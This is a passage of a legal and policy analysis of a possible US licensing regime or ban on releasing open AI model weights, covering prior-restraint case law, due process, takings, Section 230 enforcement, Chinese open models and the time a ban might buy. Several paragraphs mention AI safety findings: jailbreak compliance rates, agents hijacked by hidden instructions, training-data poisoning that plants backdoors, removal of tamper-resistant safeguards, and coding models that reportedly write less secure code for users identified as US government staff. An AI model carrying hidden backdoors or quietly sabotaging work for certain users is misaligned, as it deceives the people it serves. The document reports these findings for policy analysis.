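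The government would find it harder to show exactly what it wanted to suppress than it did in United States v. Progressive, where it objected to about a fifth of Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb and was willing to let the magazine print the rest. Nobody can cross out the dangerous part of a weights file that way, so an order would also block all the harmless uses. The whole case would depend on tests of the model, and the developer would need a chance to challenge them.

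The 1979 court order barring *The Progressive* from publishing an article on hydrogen bomb design lost its purpose once a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. A licence procedure therefore needs a way to reopen a refusal when an equally capable model becomes public.

### The *Freedman* safeguards

Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without submitting it. The state admitted that it would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The board had no deadline for its decisions. If it rejected a film, the exhibitor had to sue and could not show the film in the meantime. In the only reported case with a known timetable, the first court ruling took four months and the final one took six.

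The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It allowed states to require advance submission, but only with three safeguards:

- The censor must, within a short fixed period, either grant the licence or go to court. Any restraint before the court rules must only preserve the existing position, and for the shortest practical time.
- The procedure must assure a prompt final decision by a judge.
- The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film.

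Freedman could challenge the law even though he had never applied for a licence. The Court said a person may bring such a challenge even if a properly written law could forbid what he did. If the same rule applied to weights, a developer that posted a dangerous model might escape punishment because Congress had left a deadline out of the law.

Chicago tried to comply, but in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968) the Supreme Court held that 50 to 57 days was too long for the city to take before going to court. The police superintendent had three days to inspect a film and three more to decide, and an appeal board then had several weeks to watch the film, hold a hearing and rule. A local court rule provided for a hearing within five days of the exhibitor's answer, but nothing required a prompt decision. The trial judge had said he wanted to change the rule because he saw no reason to put free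 speech cases ahead of injury claims.

*Freedman* suggested New York's law on obscene books as a model. That law required a judge to begin the hearing within one day after both sides had stated their cases, and to rule within two days after it ended. Maryland later amended its film law to provide a prompt court decision and put the burden of proof on the censorship board throughout. Justice William O. Douglas described these changes in a later Supreme Court dissent, but he still objected because he thought the First Amendment forbade film censorship however fast it was.

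### Where the Court has asked for less

In *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990), the Supreme Court considered licences for sexually oriented businesses. Three justices in the lead opinion required the first two safeguards but not the third. They reasoned that the city was not judging particular books or films, and that an owner whose whole business depended on the licence had enough reason to sue. Three other justices would have required all three safeguards.

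The Supreme Court went further in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). Chicago required a permit for park events with more than 50 people, and organisers of rallies to legalise marijuana argued that the city had to go to court whenever it refused one. The justices unanimously disagreed, because the permit rules did not depend on what anyone said. The city only had to give officials clear standards and ensure that a court could effectively review their decisions.

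The government would argue that a release licence is more like the park permit because officials test what a model can do. Like the argument for content neutrality, this one is stronger for hacking tests than for biology tests. But the park rules concerned the time and place of an event, while refusing a release licence keeps the weights private everywhere. A careful drafter should therefore include all three *Freedman* safeguards, even though a court might decide the third was unnecessary.

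### Prepublication review

CIA employees promise to submit their writing for review before publication. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit enforced that promise but said the agency should answer within 30 days. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take the profits of a former officer who had published without review. A private developer has made no such promise and usually has no access to state secrets, so these cases give little support for a release licence.

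The arms-export rules are a closer comparison, because they have required people with no government contract to get approval. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), the Ninth Circuit upheld controls on exporting technical data by reading them narrowly. If the data had both peaceful and military uses, prosecutors had to show that the exporter knew or had reason to know of the military purpose. The same year, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that it was unconstitutional to make private researchers get a licence before sharing ideas about cryptography.

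The State Department nonetheless refused Daniel Bernstein permission to publish his encryption code and paper, as Rozenshtein recounts in Lawfare. The district court held that this was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The Commerce Department had taken over encryption exports by the time the Ninth Circuit ruled in 1999. Its rules generally gave officials 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President, but they set no deadline for the President and gave the applicant no meaningful route to court. The Ninth Circuit found that this failed *Freedman*, in an opinion it later withdrew. A federal trial judge in Ohio had reached the opposite result in Peter Junger's case in 1998, reasoning that the rules were aimed at what encryption software does, not at expression. The Sixth Circuit revived the case without settling that question.

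Such reviews can be slow. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed to take its gun files down until officials decided whether the export rules covered them, and the decision took about two years. Judge Edith Jones, dissenting from the Fifth Circuit's 2016 ruling, called the rules a prior restraint that lacked the *Freedman* safeguards.

### Building the safeguards in

Vagle proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime for weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is the safer choice because unnecessary protections would only require the government to pay for some extra judges and lawyers. If Congress omits them and courts later hold that weights are speech, the whole licensing system could be struck down after companies have started to rely on it.

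Mark and Scher reach similar advice by classifying a licence for open release as an "administrative" prior restraint. They think it can be lawful if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and if the government bears the burden of justification. They also argue that safety tests target dangerous conduct, not opinions, though they admit that tests for biological weapons may depend on the content of text. They recommend planning for strong First Amendment protection. The paper's current version, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), includes a caveat that it is a starting point for further work.

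Mark and Scher also identify a delay that none of the film cases involved. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or companies identical questions. They put the maximum wait at 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. An agency that had to repeat the process whenever it changed its application form would soon be asking about outdated models, so Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt it.

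The Anthropic draft does well under *Freedman* because a judge would decide first. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional orders would leave it to the developer to sue, which might satisfy the looser approach in *FW/PBS* but probably not all three *Freedman* safeguards. An export rule would be weaker still, because Commerce could set itself a deadline but could not require a court to rule quickly, and ECRA removes the usual right to sue. The June order to Anthropic offered even less protection because, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, it followed no public process.

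### One application from filing to release

A company wants to publish the weights of a model that exceeds the compute threshold for testing. The timetable below shows one way to handle its application while complying with *Freedman*. All the time limits are illustrative.

| Day | Step | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company gives the agency secure access to the final weights, its own test results and a planned release date | *Freedman* suggested early submission so that a case could end before a film opened |
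| 3 | The agency asks for anything missing; after this it cannot restart the clock | Chicago inspected films within three days |
| 10 | Automated tests end, and clearly harmless models get a licence | None |
| 30 | Full tests end | The June 2026 order allows up to 30 days of voluntary government access |
| 33 | The agency grants the licence or sends a proposed refusal with reasons and scores | None |
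| 38 | The company replies | None |
| 40 | The agency grants the licence or sues to stop the release | The Court rejected 50 to 57 days in Chicago |
| 54 | A federal judge holds a hearing | New York's book law allowed one day |
| 61 | The judge rules | New York's book law allowed two days after the hearing |
| 91 | An appeals court rules | The Pentagon Papers case went through three levels of court in 15 days |

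A censor can watch a film in two hours, so the time limits in the film cases may be a poor guide to whether forty days is too long for reviewing a model. The Court has also accepted longer limits outside the film cases. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), it gave customs officials 14 days to go to court after seizing suspected obscene material, and gave the trial court 60 days to finish the case.

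A laboratory trial with novices can take months, so it would not fit into this timetable. The company could submit a near-final version early so the trial could begin, and the agency could then check whether later training had changed the result. If the company waited until the model was finished, the agency could ask the judge for one extension, perhaps 60 days, after showing that the first tests gave specific cause for concern. An automatic extension would recreate Maryland's open-ended delay.

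The agency might also miss the day-40 deadline. Under *Freedman*, silence cannot count as a refusal, so the agency would have to issue the licence, and a clerical mistake could put a dangerous model online permanently. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the agency to warn the company and a duty judge five days before the deadline. The judge could keep the weights private for a few more days, but only if the agency explained the delay.

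Some of the agency's evidence may be secret, especially if the agency uses the classified hacking test that the June order created. The company should at least get its scores, a description of each ability that caused concern, and an unclassified summary of the rest. Lawyers and an outside expert with security clearances could examine the secret material and question the agency's testers in a closed hearing. In the *Progressive* case, cleared defence lawyers had trouble answering secret evidence because they could not discuss it with their clients. The judge should therefore not rely on a secret result if the company cannot meaningfully respond to the summary.

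At the hearing, the agency would have to prove that the model met the statute's danger test. The company could argue that the test was unreliable, that other public models were equally capable, or that the statute violated the First Amendment.

If the company won, it could normally publish at once, which would make the government's appeal pointless. The order could instead take effect after seven days, during which an appeals court could extend the restraint if the government had a strong case. Courts did something similar in 1971, when a trial judge ruled for the *Times* but other courts kept the restraint in place until the Supreme Court decided.

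If the agency won in court, the company could reapply after retraining the model or after someone else published an equally capable one. The refusal could end after a year unless the agency returned to court with current evidence.

### Due process claims

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of property without due process. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide what procedures are required by weighing the private interest, the risk of a mistake and how much extra safeguards would likely reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards. Courts usually expect notice and a hearing before an impartial decision-maker.

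A developer refused a licence would first have to identify what it had lost. Mark and Scher focus on when a developer becomes entitled to a licence. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a lecturer on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when his university did not renew it, because he had only hoped to stay. A statute that says the agency "shall" license any model that passes the tests would entitle the developer of a passing model to a licence. Congress could avoid creating that entitlement by writing "may", but that would give officials the open-ended discretion that First Amendment cases forbid.

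Mark and Scher suggest that licences should lapse unless renewed, so that developers do not acquire a permanent right. This could work for online access but not for open weights, because people would still have the copies they had downloaded after the licence expired.

The developer also owns its weights, whatever the licensing law says. President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the company should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it, even though the case concerned national security. A developer that received a sudden secret order could make a strong claim under *Ralls*, but the claim would probably fail if the government had followed the timetable above. A developer that won would usually get a fair hearing, not permission to publish.

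Officials can sometimes act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let the city seize spoiled poultry without a prior hearing. A government that learned of a dangerous upload an hour beforehand would rely on that case, but it would need evidence of the emergency and would have to hold a hearing promptly afterwards.

A developer that officials had singled out could also bring an equal protection claim. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot easement from a homeowner before it would connect her to the water supply, though it asked others for only 15 feet. The Court let her sue as a "class of one" because she alleged that the difference was irrational. Mark and Scher think such claims against an AI licensing agency would rarely succeed if the agency keeps records of why it treated companies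 differently.

### Takings claims

The Fifth Amendment also requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, so secret weights probably can too. But a release ban lets the developer keep the weights and restricts only one use of them.

Courts usually judge such restrictions under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), weighing the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the nature of the government's action. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling old objects made with eagle feathers. The owners lost the most profitable use of the objects but could still keep them, display them or give them away. A release ban would do roughly the reverse, since the developer could sell access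 to its model but could not give the weights to the public.

Most takings claims would therefore be weak. A company with a paid online service would keep much of the model's value, and a laboratory that had always planned to give the model away would struggle to prove a financial loss. The strongest claim would come from a company that had spent heavily before Congress passed the ban and whose whole business depended on open release, for example by selling support to people who ran its models. A short delay for testing would be hard to challenge on its own. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month building moratorium was not automatically a taking. Even a company that won its claim would normally receive money rather than permission to release the weights.

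## Enforcement and what a US ban could reach

Officials can refuse a licence or go to court only if they know a release is coming. Large companies will usually tell them. The voluntary review under the June 2026 order could give some warning, but Fortune (2026) reported in August that the administration had not disclosed when companies would begin using it. Open models were also reportedly exempt, so a ban would need its own notice requirement.

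Officials would have other clues about a start-up that ignored that duty. Developers often add support for an unreleased model to public software libraries so that people can run it on release day, and cloud companies know who is renting thousands of chips. A small staff could watch for both signs, but it would probably miss a few people who rent some machines for a week, fine-tune an existing model for hacking and post it as soon as it is finished.

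### Before the upload

Enforcement works best while the developer and its cloud provider hold the only copies. A judge can order the company to keep the weights private, the agency can ask hosting sites to refuse the file, and anyone who disobeys is easy to identify and find.

An order becomes less useful with each extra copy of a model's weights. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to them on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Meta asked websites to take down copies of the model, but people kept sharing it.

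### Hosting sites and Section 230

Once a model is online, the quickest step is to ask the host to remove it. A large American platform would probably comply if the request was based on a clear statute. If it refused, the government's options would depend partly on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Courts have applied Section 230 to downloadable apps as well as text, so a host could probably invoke it for weights that a user uploaded, though a developer could not invoke it for a model it posted itself.

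Section 230 blocks many civil suits, possibly including those brought by the government. In *United States v. eBay* (2024), the Justice Department sued over users' sales of devices that disable cars' emission controls. A federal trial judge dismissed the case, partly because of Section 230. If Congress relied on civil fines against hosts, suits to collect them could fail for the same reason unless Congress wrote an exception to Section 230.

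Section 230 does not limit prosecutions under federal criminal law, so the Justice Department could charge a host that knowingly kept banned weights online. In *Doe v. Backpage.com* (2016), the First Circuit confined this exception to prosecutions, so Section 230 would still apply to a civil suit over the same crime. State prosecutors have no such exception, because Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it. California, for example, would have trouble charging Hugging Face under its own ban.

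Prosecutors would also have to prove what the host knew. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for aiding a terrorist attack merely because they knew the group behind it used their services. A host's general awareness that some uploads are illegal would therefore be weak evidence, and a notice naming a particular file would be much stronger.

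Such notices could follow the Take It Down Act of 2025, which gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. A rule on weights would need a shorter deadline, since thousands of people can download a popular model within hours. The host could also block new uploads with the same hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, but changing a single weight changes the hash. Comparing the weights themselves would catch lightly modified copies, but it would cost more and work less well on merged or heavily retrained models.

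### Mirrors, torrents and people abroad

People also get models from sources other than American hosts. Alibaba runs ModelScope, a Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face, and BitTorrent needs no host at all. File size is only a modest obstacle. At four bits each, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights take up about 800 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit home connection could download in about 18 hours.

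Running the model is harder, because the weights alone would fill the memory of ten 80-gigabyte data-centre chips. Most hobbyists would have to rent those chips from a cloud company, and the government could ask American cloud companies to refuse.

Pirate sites are a fair guide to what happens when the government pursues mirrors. In 2022 US authorities seized more than 200 domain names belonging to Z-Library, which distributes copyrighted books, and Argentine police arrested two Russians accused of running it. The site came back at new addresses, and in 2024 the two reportedly escaped house arrest before Argentina could extradite them.

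Punishing a foreign developer would be harder still. Courts assume that a federal statute does not apply abroad unless Congress clearly says otherwise. Congress could extend a ban to foreign releases that reach American users, but prosecutors would still need custody of the defendant. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and France generally does not extradite its own citizens, so engineers at DeepSeek and Mistral could avoid trial in the United States by staying in their home countries.

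Foreign engineers who release models in defiance of a US ban might be arrested if they travel to the United States. In 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, after he spoke at a conference in Las Vegas, because his employer sold software that removed the copy protection from e-books. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against him and tried the company, ElcomSoft, but a jury acquitted it. The threat of arrest may keep some engineers from travelling, but it would not take a model offline.

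### The dispute over Chinese models in 2026

A ban on American releases would not affect the main Chinese open models, so officials looked for other ways to restrict them. In 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*, citing Axios. The department also discussed putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List. The White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for failures. Advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked the draft rules, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*.

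The argument resumed in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3's improvements came from changes to its architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Senior officials spent weeks debating sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing *The New York Times*, says OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worked against them.

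On July 24, opponents of a ban published a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). About two dozen companies and groups signed it at first, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*, and Lawfare later counted more than 230. The signatories admit that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban because, they argue, defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. On distillation, they ask for targeted legal remedies against theft, without broad limits on the technique.

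Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, so the letter is better evidence of the industry's interests than of the risks. OpenAI signed, although the *Times* had reported that it was lobbying for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Anthropic did not sign. Senator Tom Cotton took the other side on July 30, urging Commerce to counter China's "AI diffusion strategy" (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to Lutnick*, 2026).

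The administration then backed away from the harshest options and turned to making American models more competitive. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* says the White House preferred banning particular models to banning them all. The White House kept this question separate from its review of American models, which a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) called a "pre-release cooperation mechanism". In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's civilian cyber agency issued a joint advisory about Chinese models. By mid-October, Commerce had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

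In November officials were discussing a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report, says the government had still "stopped short" of restricting the Chinese companies or punishing them. The November rule on overseas chips may hurt those companies, but it doesn't restrict anyone's use of their models.

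### Blocking downloads and hosting in the United States

Putting a company on the Entity List restricts what Americans can send to it, but does not by itself stop them from downloading what it publishes. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was already on the list, yet its models were available through Amazon's cloud service in October, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Full sanctions would bar most dealings with the company, although the protection for informational materials might still cover a free download.

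A ban on hosting is more practical than a ban on downloading, because the government would only have to supervise a few large cloud companies, which have compliance staff, federal contracts and a strong reason to obey. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, wanted rules mild enough that those companies would keep serving Chinese models, because he expected scaring them off would push start-ups to "sketchier providers". A rule making hosts liable could easily scare them off, since no careful company would guarantee the security of a model it cannot fully inspect.

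Ordinary downloads would be almost impossible to police. Qwen alone has 151,448 derivative models on Hugging Face, according to the Manhattan Institute, and 81% of large Chinese releases have permissive licences that allow copying and modification, against 29% of American ones. In a joint report that examined companies including Airbnb and DoorDash, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China warn that users can rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Tracing those copies is much harder than finding Huawei equipment on a cell tower. The committees' first two groups of recommendations cover building an American alternative and finding out which models are already running.

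A rule against commercial use would have some effect, because auditors can inspect a bank's software and employees can report violations. A private user who downloads a model from a foreign mirror through a VPN would run little risk of being caught. Brookings also warns that a ban would weaken American companies' incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and compares the ban to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out. The comparison is imperfect because models, unlike cars, can enter the country without passing through customs.

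### The measured danger

The measured evidence for a ban is stronger for hacking than for biology. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner say anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. The comparison with Mythos came from a competitor, but the government's standards institute, NIST, separately called the Zhipu model the most cyber-capable open model so far.

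Criminals already use such models. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that the security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several large South Korean banks with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. These cases show that open models are useful to attackers, but they don't show how many of the attacks would have failed without them.

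Some of the published comparisons reflect Chinese safety practices more than openness. In 2025 the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, tried common jailbreaks on DeepSeek's most secure model, which complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking, in which hidden instructions take over an AI agent, at least as well as any DeepSeek model. A developer can evidently publish weights with decent safeguards, though CAISI's figures do not measure whether those safeguards last after fine-tuning.

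OpenAI tested that before releasing gpt-oss by training the model on tasks related to biological threats, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking competitions. Both versions still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level. The result is reassuring, but it applies only to a 2025 model.

In biology, language models have so far done much better on tests of knowledge than at helping beginners with laboratory work. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 difficult questions about laboratory problems, o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone on tasks that together resembled the steps of building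 a virus. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the language-model group and 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The language-model group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Across all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have slightly lowered the novices' chances or more than doubled them. A ban with a threshold of a 20-percentage-point gain, like the example in the First Amendment discussion, would not have covered these models. Nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models, which are considerably more capable, so this result is a poor reason to assume that the next open model is safe.

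### What a ban would cost

A ban would hamper safety research that depends on having the weights, as NTIA warned. A licence for vetted laboratories would preserve some of that work, but it would favour people with institutional connections, which many useful contributors to open software lack. A ban would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face needed an open model during the July attack because the closed ones refused to help, although closed developers could fix this by giving verified security teams fuller access.

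The economic objection is that a ban would strengthen the few companies that sell closed models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that customers who prefer a free substitute have decided that the leading models are not worth the extra money. That is a good reply to companies that want protection from cheap rivals, but it doesn't address a model that helps people break into hospital networks, because the harm falls on the hospitals rather than the model's customers. A ban with a high capability threshold would also leave most open models available, including nearly all the ones that businesses use for routine work.

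Dependence on China is a more serious worry. According to the Manhattan Institute, by April 2026 Chinese laboratories handled more than 45% of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to different models. That share would probably grow if American companies could not publish competitive weights. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents built on two leading American models. The consultancy Booz Allen tested four Chinese coding models and reported in June 2026 that three of them produced less secure code if the prompt identified the user as working for the US government.

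Hidden sabotage is also possible in principle. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute showed that as few as 250 poisoned training documents can create a backdoor in a language model. Nobody has publicly shown that the Chinese state has planted one. How much an American ban would add to these risks depends on what American companies would otherwise publish. The effect would be small at first but would grow if the government's effort to promote American open models succeeded.

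### How much time a ban would buy

A ban on American releases delays a dangerous ability only until a foreign company publishes an equally capable model. Suppose a closed model with that ability appears first. A foreign open model matches it *F* months later, and without the ban an American company would have published a matching model *A* months later. The ban then buys:

delay = *F* − *A* months, or nothing if *A* is larger

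The British figure for *F* in hacking is 4 to 7 months, and the Zhipu model, at five months, is within that range. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives some broader estimates, including Mozilla's in September that open models were three to six months behind. Epoch AI later put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and the gap could reach nine months if American companies stop distillation. The table shows the delay in months.

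| Foreign open model arrives after | American release on the same day as the closed model | American release 3 months later | American release 6 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 months | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 months | 9 | 6 | 3 |

American companies have rarely published weights as capable as the best closed model at the time, so the two right-hand columns are more realistic. On these assumptions, a ban would usually cause a delay of zero to six months.

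The estimate also assumes that foreign companies keep publishing, which has become less certain. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their newest models' offensive hacking skills. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that China's draft export controls also require companies to register covered exports before the rules are final. However, according to The Straits Times, the draft would exempt technology already in the public domain and could grant automatic licences for other open-source exports.

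A small chance of a long gap can greatly increase the delay expected from a ban. Suppose an American company would otherwise publish a model after three months. A foreign equivalent has a 75% chance of arriving after seven months and a 25% chance of being delayed to 24 months by Chinese restrictions. The expected delay is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 21, or about eight months, and nearly two thirds of that comes from the less likely case. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows why supporters of a ban should care at least as much about Beijing's export policy as about the details of American law.

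Chip controls can also lengthen the gap. Zhipu expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but one of Reuters' unnamed sources said the new American rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Another said the time between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing, which is a worst case. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by VOA, expects limits on computing to affect the large training runs behind flagship models, while blocking distillation would slow smaller updates sooner. Export controls can gain time, according to Just Security, but it is doubtful that they can determine who leads in AI.

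The value of a few months' delay depends on how defenders use it. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix known flaws in equipment at the edge of their networks, such as VPN gateways, and fully fixed only about 54% of them. Four months would therefore help an organisation that patches promptly, especially if it could use the closed model to find flaws first, but slower organisations would stay exposed. Four months would help less in biology, because new vaccines, laboratory controls and DNA-screening rules take longer than a software update.

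### Narrower measures

A temporary delay could achieve nearly everything in the table, because withholding an American model gains no more time once a foreign company has published an equally capable one. Congress could hold back a model for, say, nine months after its first closed launch, and let the developer publish earlier if regulators found that an equivalent was already public. This would burden speech much less than a permanent ban. A fixed delay would be a mistake for a model too dangerous for anyone to publish, so the law would need to allow extensions based on new evidence.

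Compulsory testing before release could separate those models from the rest, and it fits the tiered approach that Özcan and colleagues recommend, in which developers earn wider release by demonstrating safety. It would not apply to models published in China. For those, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. The model would remain available, but American hospitals and utilities would learn what to prepare for, and regulators could use the assessment to decide whether an American model added any risk.

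*Removing hazardous material from the training data* has better experimental support than most technical safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data with dual-use biology filtered out, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing post-training methods, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or by a search tool. They were also small, and a larger model might work out more of what was missing.

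Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out papers on how viruses become more transmissible and still have a useful assistant, but finding a flaw in a program takes largely the same skill as repairing it.

*Tamper-resistant safeguards* are meant to make a finished model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. TAR, a 2024 method, withstood thousands of fine-tuning steps in its developers' tests, but other researchers later broke it with fairly small changes to how they ran the fine-tuning. Congress could reward a safeguard that survives independent attack, but it should not accept a developer's assurance that nobody can remove its safeguard.

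The Manhattan Institute proposes an incentive instead of a ban. The leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against distillation and other security threats. To get it, they would have to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. Dangerous versions would stay private, and users would have an American alternative to Qwen. The proposal is weak as a safety measure because a fixed schedule puts pressure on evaluators to pass a model that is due, and because a laboratory that did not need antitrust protection could still publish any model.
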